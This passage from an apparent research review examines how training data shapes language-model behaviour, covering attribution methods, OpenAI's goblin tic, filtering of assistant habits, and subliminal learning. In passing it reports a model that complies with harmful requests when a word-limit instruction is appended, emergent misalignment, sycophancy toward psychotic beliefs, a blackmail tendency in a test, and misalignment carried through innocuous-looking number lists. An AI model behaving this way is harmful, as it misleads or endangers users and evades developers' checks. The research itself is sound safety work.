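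The interventions also changed the models' in-context learning, which is how much they benefit from earlier text when predicting later text. In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, and Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that the heads support it. But any use of context helps a model predict repetitive text, so the repetitive text could also have improved in-context learning in other ways. They concede that such confounders are possible.

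### Pooling documents into regions

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used large units for both the model and its training data. For the model, they used Olmo 3 7B's performance on four whole benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and STEM.

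On the corpus side, they considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret. They used classifiers to sort about 1.1 billion web pages and PDFs into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 regions, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They took up to 10,000 documents from each region and scored them with TrackStar. A region's score is the average

$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{j \in D_k} s(j),$$

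where D_k is the sample from region k and s(j) is document j's average score over the benchmark's questions. They then rescaled the scores so that, for each benchmark, the 576 regions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

If the errors in the scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the random error a hundred times smaller. Averaging does not reduce an error that the documents share, such as a bias towards a certain layout.

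Technical documentation was the highest-scoring format for ARC-Challenge and both MMLU tests, while customer support was highest for SocialIQA. SocialIQA's highest-scoring region by far, at +16.0, was customer support about literature, which consists largely of short, chatty book-club questions and answers. The same region scored −7.3 for social-science knowledge and −5.8 for STEM knowledge.

This one region makes it hard to accept Matlin and colleagues' description of the support for social reasoning as broad and evenly spread. Because the scores have a variance of 1, a region with a score of 16 accounts for 16²/576, or 44%, of all the variation between regions. Without it, the average for customer support would fall from 1.07 to about 0.42, slightly below SocialIQA's average for documentation (0.44).

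The region also has only about 34,000 of the corpus's documents, and those sampled average 245 words. The method scales every document's gradient to the same length. In their study of facts, Sindlinger and colleagues suspected that this scaling inflated the influence of very short texts. Part of the score may therefore reflect short texts in a question-and-answer layout, rather than anything about people.

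Matlin and colleagues checked the scores using unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it predicts chosen documents less well but keeps its other abilities. For each topic, they unlearned the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark and, in separate runs, 200 random documents from the same topic. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the influential documents than the random ones, as a median over 24 topics and three seeds.

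| Benchmark | Highest-scoring format (average score) | Extra accuracy lost (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Customer support (1.07) | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU social sciences | Documentation (2.40) | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | Documentation (1.97) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |
| MMLU STEM | Documentation (2.29) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |

The effect is clear but small for SocialIQA, doubtful for STEM knowledge and absent for social-science knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less harm than unlearning random ones.

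Both sets of documents in each comparison came from the same topic, so the check mainly tests the document scores that Matlin and colleagues had considered too noisy. It provides little evidence about whether they identified the right regions. When they unlearned samples from one topic at a time, the damage was usually no greater than when they unlearned random documents from the whole corpus.

A further experiment counts more directly against the map of regions. Unlearning pages about social life lowered accuracy on questions about hints, faux pas and strange stories by about 12 points more than a control did, while unlearning science pages had almost no effect, as expected if social skills came from text about social life. But the attribution scores had placed social life only in the middle of the ranking, and across all 24 topics they had essentially no correlation with how much unlearning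 each one lowered accuracy. However, unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining, since it can damage an ability that the model learned from other text.

Pooling scores across a region hides differences between its documents. Suppose 100 joke lists each score 10 and the other 9,900 documents in their region score 0. The average is 0.1, the same as if every document scored 0.1. Humour has no topic of its own in this classification and falls under entertainment, along with films, celebrities and nightlife. Gender has no topic either, and text that links nurses with women could cancel out text that links nurses with men.

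The ranking also depends on how much weight each region gets. Matlin and colleagues sampled the regions almost equally, so a rare kind of page could rank first. When they weighted the scores by the amount of text in each region, technical pages and tutorials made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA. Equal weighting suits a developer choosing which kind of page to add, while weighting by volume is closer to what the model trained on.

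### Features and the autoencoder's own data

Sparse autoencoder features seem to be a better unit for tracing concepts, since they are more specific than a benchmark and often easier to name than an attention head. Chen and colleagues tried their method on two features of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The top training samples for one feature were full of LaTeX formulas, and those for the other were full of line breaks. These results make sense, but the researchers did not retrain the model to check them.

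*Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) instead uses features to find the words in a training text that influenced a prediction. The loss on a text is a sum over its tokens, so an influence score splits into one part per token. This split is sound, since each part estimates the effect of giving more weight to one token's loss. But the parts are usually read as the contribution of each token alone, and Yu and colleagues call them unreliable because neighbouring tokens depend on one another. Their objection applies to that reading. In "The queen blamed herself", for example, the part for "herself" also depends on "queen".

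Their method inserts a sparse autoencoder at a middle layer, estimates how much each feature of the training text contributes to the influence score, and passes the result back to the tokens that activated the feature. They tested it on medical and general questions with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The features it selected affected the models' predictions more than features chosen because they were strongly or frequently active.

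That result concerns how the trained model uses its features, and nobody removed training text to see what changed. The method also treats everything before the autoencoder as fixed, so it cannot identify the text from which the model learned to compute a feature. The features are also not truly independent. Yu and colleagues tried a penalty that pushes them towards orthogonality, but left it out of their final visualisations because it reduced accuracy and sparsity.

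Tracing the origin of a feature raises a further problem, because a feature has two sets of training data. Its activation a depends on the language model's parameters θ and on the autoencoder's parameters ψ. If a document's weight increases by ε, the activation changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{d\varepsilon} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \frac{\partial a}{\partial \psi}\frac{d\psi}{d\varepsilon}.$$

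The θ term describes how the document changed the language model, and the ψ term how it changed the autoencoder, which researchers train afterwards, often on a different corpus. An influence function based on the autoencoder's reconstruction loss estimates only the ψ term. It can explain why the autoencoder has a feature for puns, but not how the language model came to recognise them.

A feature may therefore be partly an artefact of the text researchers used to train the autoencoder. If that text contained no jokes, the autoencoder might have no humour feature even though the model represents humour. If it contained thousands of comedy scripts, the autoencoder might split humour across ten features. Autoencoders of different sizes, or with different random seeds, can also divide the same model's activations differently.

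The choice of test texts can also make an attribution look more convincing than it is. If researchers measure a feature on the documents that activate it most, the influential training documents will tend to resemble those documents. A safer approach would be to train several autoencoders on different text, keep the features that recur, and measure them on separate examples.

### Attribution as similarity search

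Guide Labs builds concepts into its Steerling models during training instead of using sparse autoencoders. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes labelling the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, including categories for tone and demographics. Steerling-8B learns a direction for each concept and adds the active directions together before predicting a token, so each concept's contribution to the prediction can be calculated exactly.

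Steerling's training data attribution is much less direct. Guide Labs divided the corpus into about 11 billion short chunks and embedded each one with a separate model. To trace an output, the system averages Steerling's internal representation of it, uses a small network to map the average into the separate model's embedding space, and returns the nearest chunks. Guide Labs calls this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

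Given a chunk from the corpus, the search returns that chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This measures only how well the index works. For a repeated surname in a letter, a similarity search would probably return other letters, whereas the text that did most to speed up copying in the Pythia models included XML files and strings of gibberish.

The concept labels could be a better starting point than the search, because they record which chunks Guide Labs used to teach each direction. Researchers could remove the labels for one tone from half of those chunks, retrain a small version of the model and measure whether the direction changes. This would test only the effect of the labels, because the text would stay in the corpus and could still teach the model the concept.

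## Habits and values of chat models: creature metaphors, bold text and refusal

In 2026, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used in post-training. Researchers have mostly failed to trace more ordinary habits of chat models, such as putting words in bold or telling users that their feelings are valid, even though they could search every example in the fine-tuning data. The habits differ in how easy they are to count, which stage of training produced them, and how many examples would have been enough to teach them.

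### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company noticed the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from.

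At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT. One of these, "Nerdy", used an instruction telling the model to be playful, wise and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other ChatGPT responses.

OpenAI suspected the training behind this personality. It compared the model's answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher.

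This reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model writes more answers like these. Some of its answers then become fine-tuning examples, and training on them makes it use the word more readily in any conversation. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics.

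Most of the links in this chain rest on correlation. The comparison of answers to the same task is the best controlled, but an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again would show whether the word itself raised the reward.

The evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy instruction is weaker. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same relative proportion during training with and without the instruction. Both rates would have tripled, for example, if mentions rose from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the instruction and from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it, but the second increase would hardly matter to users. Some other part of training that encouraged goblins everywhere could also explain the parallel growth.

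The main evidence for the last step, from fine-tuning data to a new model, is that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so it may have included the old reward as well as the contaminated examples. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It reports no model trained with only one of these changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reward and the examples each contributed.

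When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. This confirms that the Nerdy instruction brought goblins out, but it doesn't test the role of the training data, because OpenAI changed the prompt and not the trained model.

The account is still fairly convincing, because the evidence from users, rewards and fine-tuning data is consistent. It explains how the habit grew but not where it began, since a reward can only favour answers that the model already writes sometimes. The goblins in those answers presumably came from earlier training, perhaps from how people who enjoy fantasy games write about their computers.

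### Why a word is easier to trace than playfulness

The investigation depended on having a word to search for. OpenAI could look for "goblin" in conversations, in answers scored during training and in fine-tuning examples, and be sure it was measuring the same thing each time. To trace playfulness, OpenAI would have needed a classifier at every step, and if the classifier had labelled enthusiasm as playfulness, OpenAI would have traced the behaviour to the wrong data.

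*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of such habits, defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs to communicate. It proposes measuring both the share of responses that contain the expression and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. A computer can calculate the first for any word, but the second requires judgement. Even creature words require some judgement, since OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. For playfulness, a reader must first judge whether the pattern is present, and then whether it was welcome.

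An experiment with planted habits shows that the difference also matters for removing a habit. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's fine-tuning and preference data after changing 5% of each to teach a chosen trait. One trait, "Goblin Weave", was working goblins into answers, and after training the model did so in half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions. The other traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding conflict.

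The researchers then tried several ways of stopping the model from learning each trait. Token filtering, which excludes from training the words that express a trait, was less reliable than the other methods on the four broad traits. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because those traits are spread over a whole answer, whereas specific words define Goblin Weave. The experiment also makes OpenAI's loop more plausible, because it shows that a small share of post-training data can produce a strong habit. OpenAI has not published the share of its data that mentioned goblins.

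Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its investigation, which is one reason so many attribution studies use Olmo. Leon Bergen, a main contributor to *Anatomy of Post-Training*, told Ai2, which develops Olmo, that his team could test which part of the training caused an effect by changing one part and comparing the result with the official models, instead of guessing.

### Filtering that did no better than chance

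Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), used this openness to test whether filtering could remove ordinary assistant habits. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, taken from before post-training, on about 25,000 example answers, 1% of the developers' dataset. To save money, they used LoRA, which trains small added components and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

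They chose seven habits that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the base model:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

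The researchers ranked the training examples for each habit in four ways: with a probe, with a language model that read and scored every example, by comparing activations, and with EK-FAC influence scores. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, fine-tuned again, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random. For every habit except refusal, the targeted removals generally did no better than the random ones.

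The most surprising result is that removing the 2,500 top-ranked examples did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 50 examples (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting those 50 by keyword would have been a cleaner test, since a ranking can miss some of them.

In one case, the probe seemed to remove the habit of citing ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also scored like the base model on every other habit. It had probably failed to become much of an assistant. A drop in one habit is therefore weak evidence that the probe removed it, unless the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact.

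Rosser and Lee checked their methods on a case with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and trained again.

| Method used to choose the 6,000 examples | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
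| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The control shows that the probe and the judge can find a harmful source when one exists, but the task is much easier than the main experiment. The risky advice looks different from ordinary conversation, so a method can succeed by recognising bad advice, as the safety classifier WildGuard did in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Rosser and Lee also removed half of the data here, compared with at most a quarter in the main experiment. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even in this easy case, so its failure on the assistant habits is weak evidence about where those habits come from.

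The judge may also have been at a disadvantage in the main experiment because its instructions were the same for every habit, apart from the description and scoring guide. It was always told to look for signs such as compliance, deference to authority and hedging, and to score most ordinary answers zero. Those signs are sensible for detecting sycophancy but odd for detecting bold text.

In a second experiment, which did not depend on any ranking, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the base model only on programming problems. All the habits except refusal still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent. The programming examples are unlikely to contain many remarks about feelings or arguments for both sides of a political question, so the model did not need examples of these habits in its fine-tuning data to show them.

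Refusal could be traced to particular training examples. It did not increase when the model trained only on programming problems. Removing the examples that the probe or judge ranked highest reduced refusal, and adding the top 25% back to the programming data restored it. The selected examples were therefore enough to teach refusal in this setting, and the model depended on them.

### Bold text

Rosser and Lee deleted all the bold markers from the fine-tuning examples and trained again, but the share of answers that used bold did not fall. This is unexpected, because bold text ought to be the easiest habit to remove, since a pair of asterisks marks it in the training text.

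A commenter who tried a quick replication with Claude's help reported a partly different result. The commenter found that removing the markers did help, provided they were removed from the right examples and not only from the programming ones. (The commenter believed that Rosser and Lee had changed only the programming data, but they describe changing all of it.) The commenter also found bold in 69% of the base model's answers when the questions came in a chat format. In the original study, the share rose from 29% to 96% with fine-tuning.

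If removing the right markers reduces bold text, the fine-tuning data taught the model at least some of the habit. But if a chat format is enough to make the base model use bold in most answers, the model already had much of the habit before fine-tuning. The commenter warned that the replication used different questions and could be wrong in subtle ways, so it is more a reason to repeat the experiment than a refutation.

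Bhalla and colleagues had more success at a later stage. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's example answers, then gave it preference training, which made its formatting heavier. When they filtered out the tokens in the preference data that expressed one kind of formatting, the model's use of that formatting generally fell back towards its level before preference training, which was not zero. The filter removed what preference training had added and left what the model had learned earlier, so the result is compatible with Rosser and Lee's.

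Bhalla and colleagues tested the filter separately on five kinds of formatting (bold, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and long dashes), and reducing one often reduced the others. Filters based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the targeted formatting less. The model seems to have learned a general style of heavily formatted answers, so searching for the source of bold text alone may be too narrow.

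### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that fine-tuning elicits most of these habits rather than teaching them. On this view, the base model can already write like several kinds of assistant, and fine-tuning makes it adopt the assistant role more reliably. The habits come with the role, so examples of any assistant at work will bring them out, even one that only solves programming problems.

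The rival explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the habits through faint signals spread over all the examples. Under both explanations, removing a tenth of the data should have little effect. The difference is that the base model should already show the habits if fine-tuning only elicits them.

To test this, Rosser and Lee started the base model's reasoning with "Okay," as its own reasoning often begins. Separately, they looked only at the base model's answers that a judge considered usable. These steps generally made the base model more like the fine-tuned one, although starting with "Okay," did not increase refusal. The difference disappeared for some habits, but a reasonable gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, which are also the habits that training on programming problems produced least.

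They also cut off a fine-tuned model's answers just before a habit appeared and let the base model continue. It usually continued with the same habit, except for refusal and validating feelings. This test somewhat favours their explanation, because the base model may be following the answer's structure without having the habit itself. For example, after an answer has set out one side of an argument, any good predictor of text is likely to set out the other.

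The habit of validating feelings fits the theory poorly. The tests suggest that the model learned this habit during fine-tuning, so filtering should have been able to remove it, but it did not. Rosser and Lee acknowledge that their explanation needs more evidence.

Even if that explanation is right, it only moves the question to an earlier stage of training. Olmo 3's intermediate training, which comes between pre-training on general text and fine-tuning, includes instructions and worked reasoning. Some of this material comes from Tulu 3, a collection of example answers that the developers later reused in the fine-tuning data. So the "base" model had already been trained on examples of how assistants answer, and some of them may have closely resembled examples in the data that Rosser and Lee filtered.

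They therefore repeated part of the work with a version of Olmo 3 from before this intermediate training. This version needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, but then showed mostly the same habits. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for the habit of validating feelings when they removed the top 10%. This fits the idea that the intermediate training taught some of the habits, but it doesn't account for all of them. Other possible sources include the web pages used in pre-training.

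The experiment's small scale limits all these conclusions. Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model and 14.5% for the base model. Training on a hundred times as much data and changing all the parameters could teach habits that a brief LoRA run only brings out. A modest effect of filtering would also be harder to detect among so many unusable answers.

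### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026) reports a similar problem with Gemini and finds a change to the data that does work. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers. One habit the paper examines is "date confusion", in which Gemini expresses doubt that the year is 2026 when it summarises a document from that year.

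The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to them. When a larger Gemini model had written the answers, the trained model showed date confusion. When the answers came from Olmo's dataset, where two other companies' models had written them, it largely did not. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must have come from the answers.

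They then looked at the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Prompts removed | Gemini's | Yes |

The first row supports Google DeepMind's claim that the date prompts are sufficient for the habit. Its claim that they are also necessary is too strong, because the third row shows that the habit survived without them. Gemini's answers to the other prompts were also enough to teach it, though the second row shows that Olmo's answers on dates can override their influence. When a bad example is deleted, the model has to learn the right behaviour from the rest of the data, while a replacement gives it an example of what to do instead.

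The researchers saw the same pattern with role-play prompts and with a tendency to blackmail people in an artificial test. This pattern also matches *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, where rewriting answers worked and deleting them did not. As Google DeepMind points out, attribution methods that predict the effect of removing a few examples are badly suited to a habit that a model can learn from any large enough part of the data.

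Unlike some other habits, Gemini's tendency to express distress after users repeatedly told it that it was wrong depended little on which teacher model had written the answers. The tendency fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, so it may have come from something specific to Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts, but they did not pursue this.

### A harmful habit that filtering reduced

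Filtering worked much better in Goodfire's study of Olmo 2. Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with a formatting instruction such as "(no more than 50 words)".

To find the source, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which preference training had produced this change. For each prompt, they ran the new, harmful answer and the old refusal through the earlier model and subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's. Averaging these differences gave them a direction for the habit. They then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the direction. Adding the direction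 to the earlier model's activations also made it comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present, so the direction was quite specific.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer declined it. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs again had a larger effect than removing them, reducing harmful answers by 78%, though it made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

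At this size, the probe beat both a language model that scored toxicity and a gradient-based method, though both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Running the probe on the full dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for the language model and $320 for the gradient-based method.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every pair that involved any of four language models, out of the 20 that had written the answers. This doesn't establish that those four models were the main source. Removing them would have removed more than a third of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally. Four ranking methods also picked four different sets of models, and the 84% is for the set that gave the largest reduction.

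Rosser and Lee included a version of Goodfire's activation method among their four, so the choice of method does not explain why one study succeeded and the other mostly failed. The two studies examined different habits. Olmo 2 refused the requests in Goodfire's study before preference training, so it must have learned to comply during that stage, whose data Goodfire filtered. Each relevant pair also contrasted compliance directly with refusal, which made the habit easier for the model to learn and for the researchers to trace.

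Refusal was the behaviour that filtering could change in both studies. This may be because refusals differ sharply from ordinary answers and most training examples give no reason to refuse. For example, a programming exercise can show a model how an assistant talks, but not when it should refuse.

Bhalla and colleagues used keywords to filter out preference pairs that could make a model more willing to write objectionable fan fiction. Preference training still made the model somewhat more willing to do so. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from fine-tuning, an earlier training stage. They suggest that other preference pairs, perhaps about ordinary fan fiction, had strengthened what the model learned from fine-tuning.

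### Predicting 265 values before training

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict, without training on a dataset, what it will teach a model. A "value" here is a general consideration that affects how a model answers a subjective question, such as "playfulness & humor", "mental health sensitivity" or "luxury". The study measures 265 values in Olmo 3 with 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other.

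For each question, a judge model rates how strongly the answer favours each value, and the value with the higher rating wins. The researchers turn these wins into a score s for every value, much as chess ratings summarise the results of games. The scores are chosen so that the probability of value i beating value j is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

A value whose score is one point higher than another's should therefore win about 73% of the time.

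The scores changed most during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and during preference training. Scores for safety-related values rose during instruction fine-tuning and fell during preference training. The fall agrees with Goodfire's finding that preference training made Olmo 2 more compliant. Reinforcement learning changed the scores little, perhaps because Olmo 3's rewards depended only on whether answers were correct or followed instructions.

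To predict the effect of preference training, the researchers built a direction φ_v for each value v from example answers that express it. They then averaged how far each preference pair points along it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \varphi_v^\top\left[h(p_i, y_i^+) - h(p_i, y_i^-)\right].$$

Here N is the number of pairs, p_i is a prompt, y_i⁺ and y_i⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and h is the model's activation before this training. For fine-tuning, the model's own answer replaces the rejected one, as in Projection Difference. The researchers used the averages only to rank the values by expected change. A positive average alone is not enough to predict that a value will rise, because the directions may share a component that almost any dataset would match.

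Sun, Conmy and Engels's short paper on this work, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes during preference training. That is a strong result for a method that needs no training run. But it also reports that most of the change came from Olmo 3 refusing less often.

Refusal affects the scores for many values because of how the test defines those values. For "intellectual property rights", for example, the answer that expresses the value most strongly is often a refusal to help someone copy protected work. If a model becomes less willing to refuse, its scores for this value and many others that involve refusing will fall. A method that detected only the drop in refusals could then rank much of the list correctly.

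The researchers tried to remove this problem by writing new questions and sample answers that involve no refusals. The changes in values still correlated, though less strongly, with how much each value had involved refusal in the original test. Safety-related values seem to change together even when refusing is not an option. On several datasets, the predictions were better than refusal alone could explain, but the researchers describe their results as somewhat inconclusive.

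The prediction for a single value, such as playfulness, can be poor even when the correlation across all 265 values is good. Playful answers are seldom refusals, so a dataset that teaches a model to refuse less could raise playfulness in the predicted ranking, along with luxury and sexual freedom, even if the dataset contains no jokes.

The study also argues more generally against relying on lists of influential examples, because "any behavior will necessarily have a most influential datapoint". After preference training, for instance, Olmo 3 went along with a user's psychotic beliefs. The top-ranked preference pair favoured compliance over refusal, while the lowest-ranked pair favoured refusal. The top-ranked pair seems to explain the behaviour, but the ranking does not explain why the model learned from the first kind of pair and not the second. Goodfire's data also contained both kinds,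 and in one of its lowest-ranked pairs the preferred response was a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's programme.

The argument is right about rankings but does not apply to retraining. Goodfire's list of top pairs would have been only suggestive without the 63% reduction, and Rosser and Lee's lists must have looked plausible until the habits survived retraining.

An average over the whole dataset accounts for opposing examples, unlike a list of the top ones. In the study, 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as all of it, so the signal was spread widely. That would help explain why removing the top tenth of the examples for a habit can make so little difference.

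Predictions based on the average can still be wrong. In one preference dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that Olmo 3 would become safer, but it became less safe because even the preferred answers were less safe than those it would have written itself. Values changed more clearly when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 16,000 pairs than when they kept the original labels, which suggests that the starting model was easier to push towards safety than away from it.

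Bhalla and colleagues made similar predictions with groups of sparse autoencoder features. The differences between preferred and rejected answers in Olmo 3's preference data predicted how the features would change in the trained model's answers, with an R² of 0.9. They measured these changes on prompts from the same dataset, so the result may not carry over to other conversations. For features tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² fell to 0.58.

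Bhalla and colleagues also made a model more playful by adding a bonus during preference training that depended on how far an answer's activations pointed along a playfulness direction. The larger the bonus, the more playful the model became and the worse it did on general benchmarks. A similar adjustment to reduce sycophancy had little effect, and they think the data contained too few clear examples of sycophancy. Preference data can therefore strengthen a playful manner, as OpenAI's Nerdy reward apparently did by accident. But the researchers took the playfulness direction from the model as it was before preference training, so the model had already learned to represent playfulness from earlier text.

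## Traits learned from data that never mention them

In experiments on subliminal learning, a language model acquires a trait from another model's output, although a reader would recognise nothing about the trait in that output. Most ways of tracing a trait rely on its source resembling it in some way. For example, OpenAI found the source of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins by searching for the word "goblin". Even the indirect evidence for a rule of grammar usually shares some structure with the sentences it helps a model get right.

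### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published a later version in *Nature* in April 2026. They started with two copies of one model. They gave the first copy, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, through either fine-tuning or a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded any answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list. The researchers trained the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists without the owl instruction, then asked it for its favourite animal.

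A control student trains in the same way on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, to account for any effect of training on numbers in general. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a news report on the published version, reports that with GPT-4.1 the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the controls. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through filtered data.

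*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 number lists per student and confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. In a similar test with politicians, the control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher favoured Trump named him in about 78%. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

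They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists. It barely beat chance (an AUROC of 0.53), and they concluded that no specific number carries the preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the frequencies of the numbers can still matter. They replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, based only on how often the biased teacher began a list with each number. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Both results can hold because a slight excess of certain numbers is nearly useless for classifying one list but can add up over 10,000 of them. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so the signal in those models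 probably depends more on the sequences.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, one sufficiently small gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the training text is about (as summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

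A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + δ the teacher's parameters after it has acquired the trait. Let J be the table of derivatives of the model's output on some prompt with respect to the parameters. If δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ. A student that takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference changes its parameters by

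$$\Delta = \eta J^\top J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^\top \Delta = \eta \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If δ was a small gradient step that made "owl" a more probable answer, the student's step also makes "owl" more probable or leaves its probability unchanged. The teacher's numbers differ from the student's only because of the parameter change that produced the trait, so the student partly reproduces that change by matching the numbers.

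Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two parameters, a and b, both set to 0. The model's preference for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 0.2, so it writes 0.2. When the student learns to write 0.2 by gradient descent, its a and b rise equally, to 0.1 each, so it gains half the teacher's preference. If the student were instead a different model that writes b − a, learning to write 0.2 would lower its a to −0.1, and its preference for owls would fall.

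*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for a small image classifier. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student is given only random noise and learns to match extra outputs of the teacher that are not used to classify digits. The student still recognises digits better than chance, provided it started from the teacher's initial parameters.

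The theorem gives the direction of a small step, not the size of the effect after thousands of steps. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its preference from a system prompt, because that teacher has the same parameters as the student (δ = 0).

In practice, a shared start helps greatly but is not essential. Tang and colleagues varied what teacher and student had in common, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters and, for the last row of the table, OLMo models with about a billion. They counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was.

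| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
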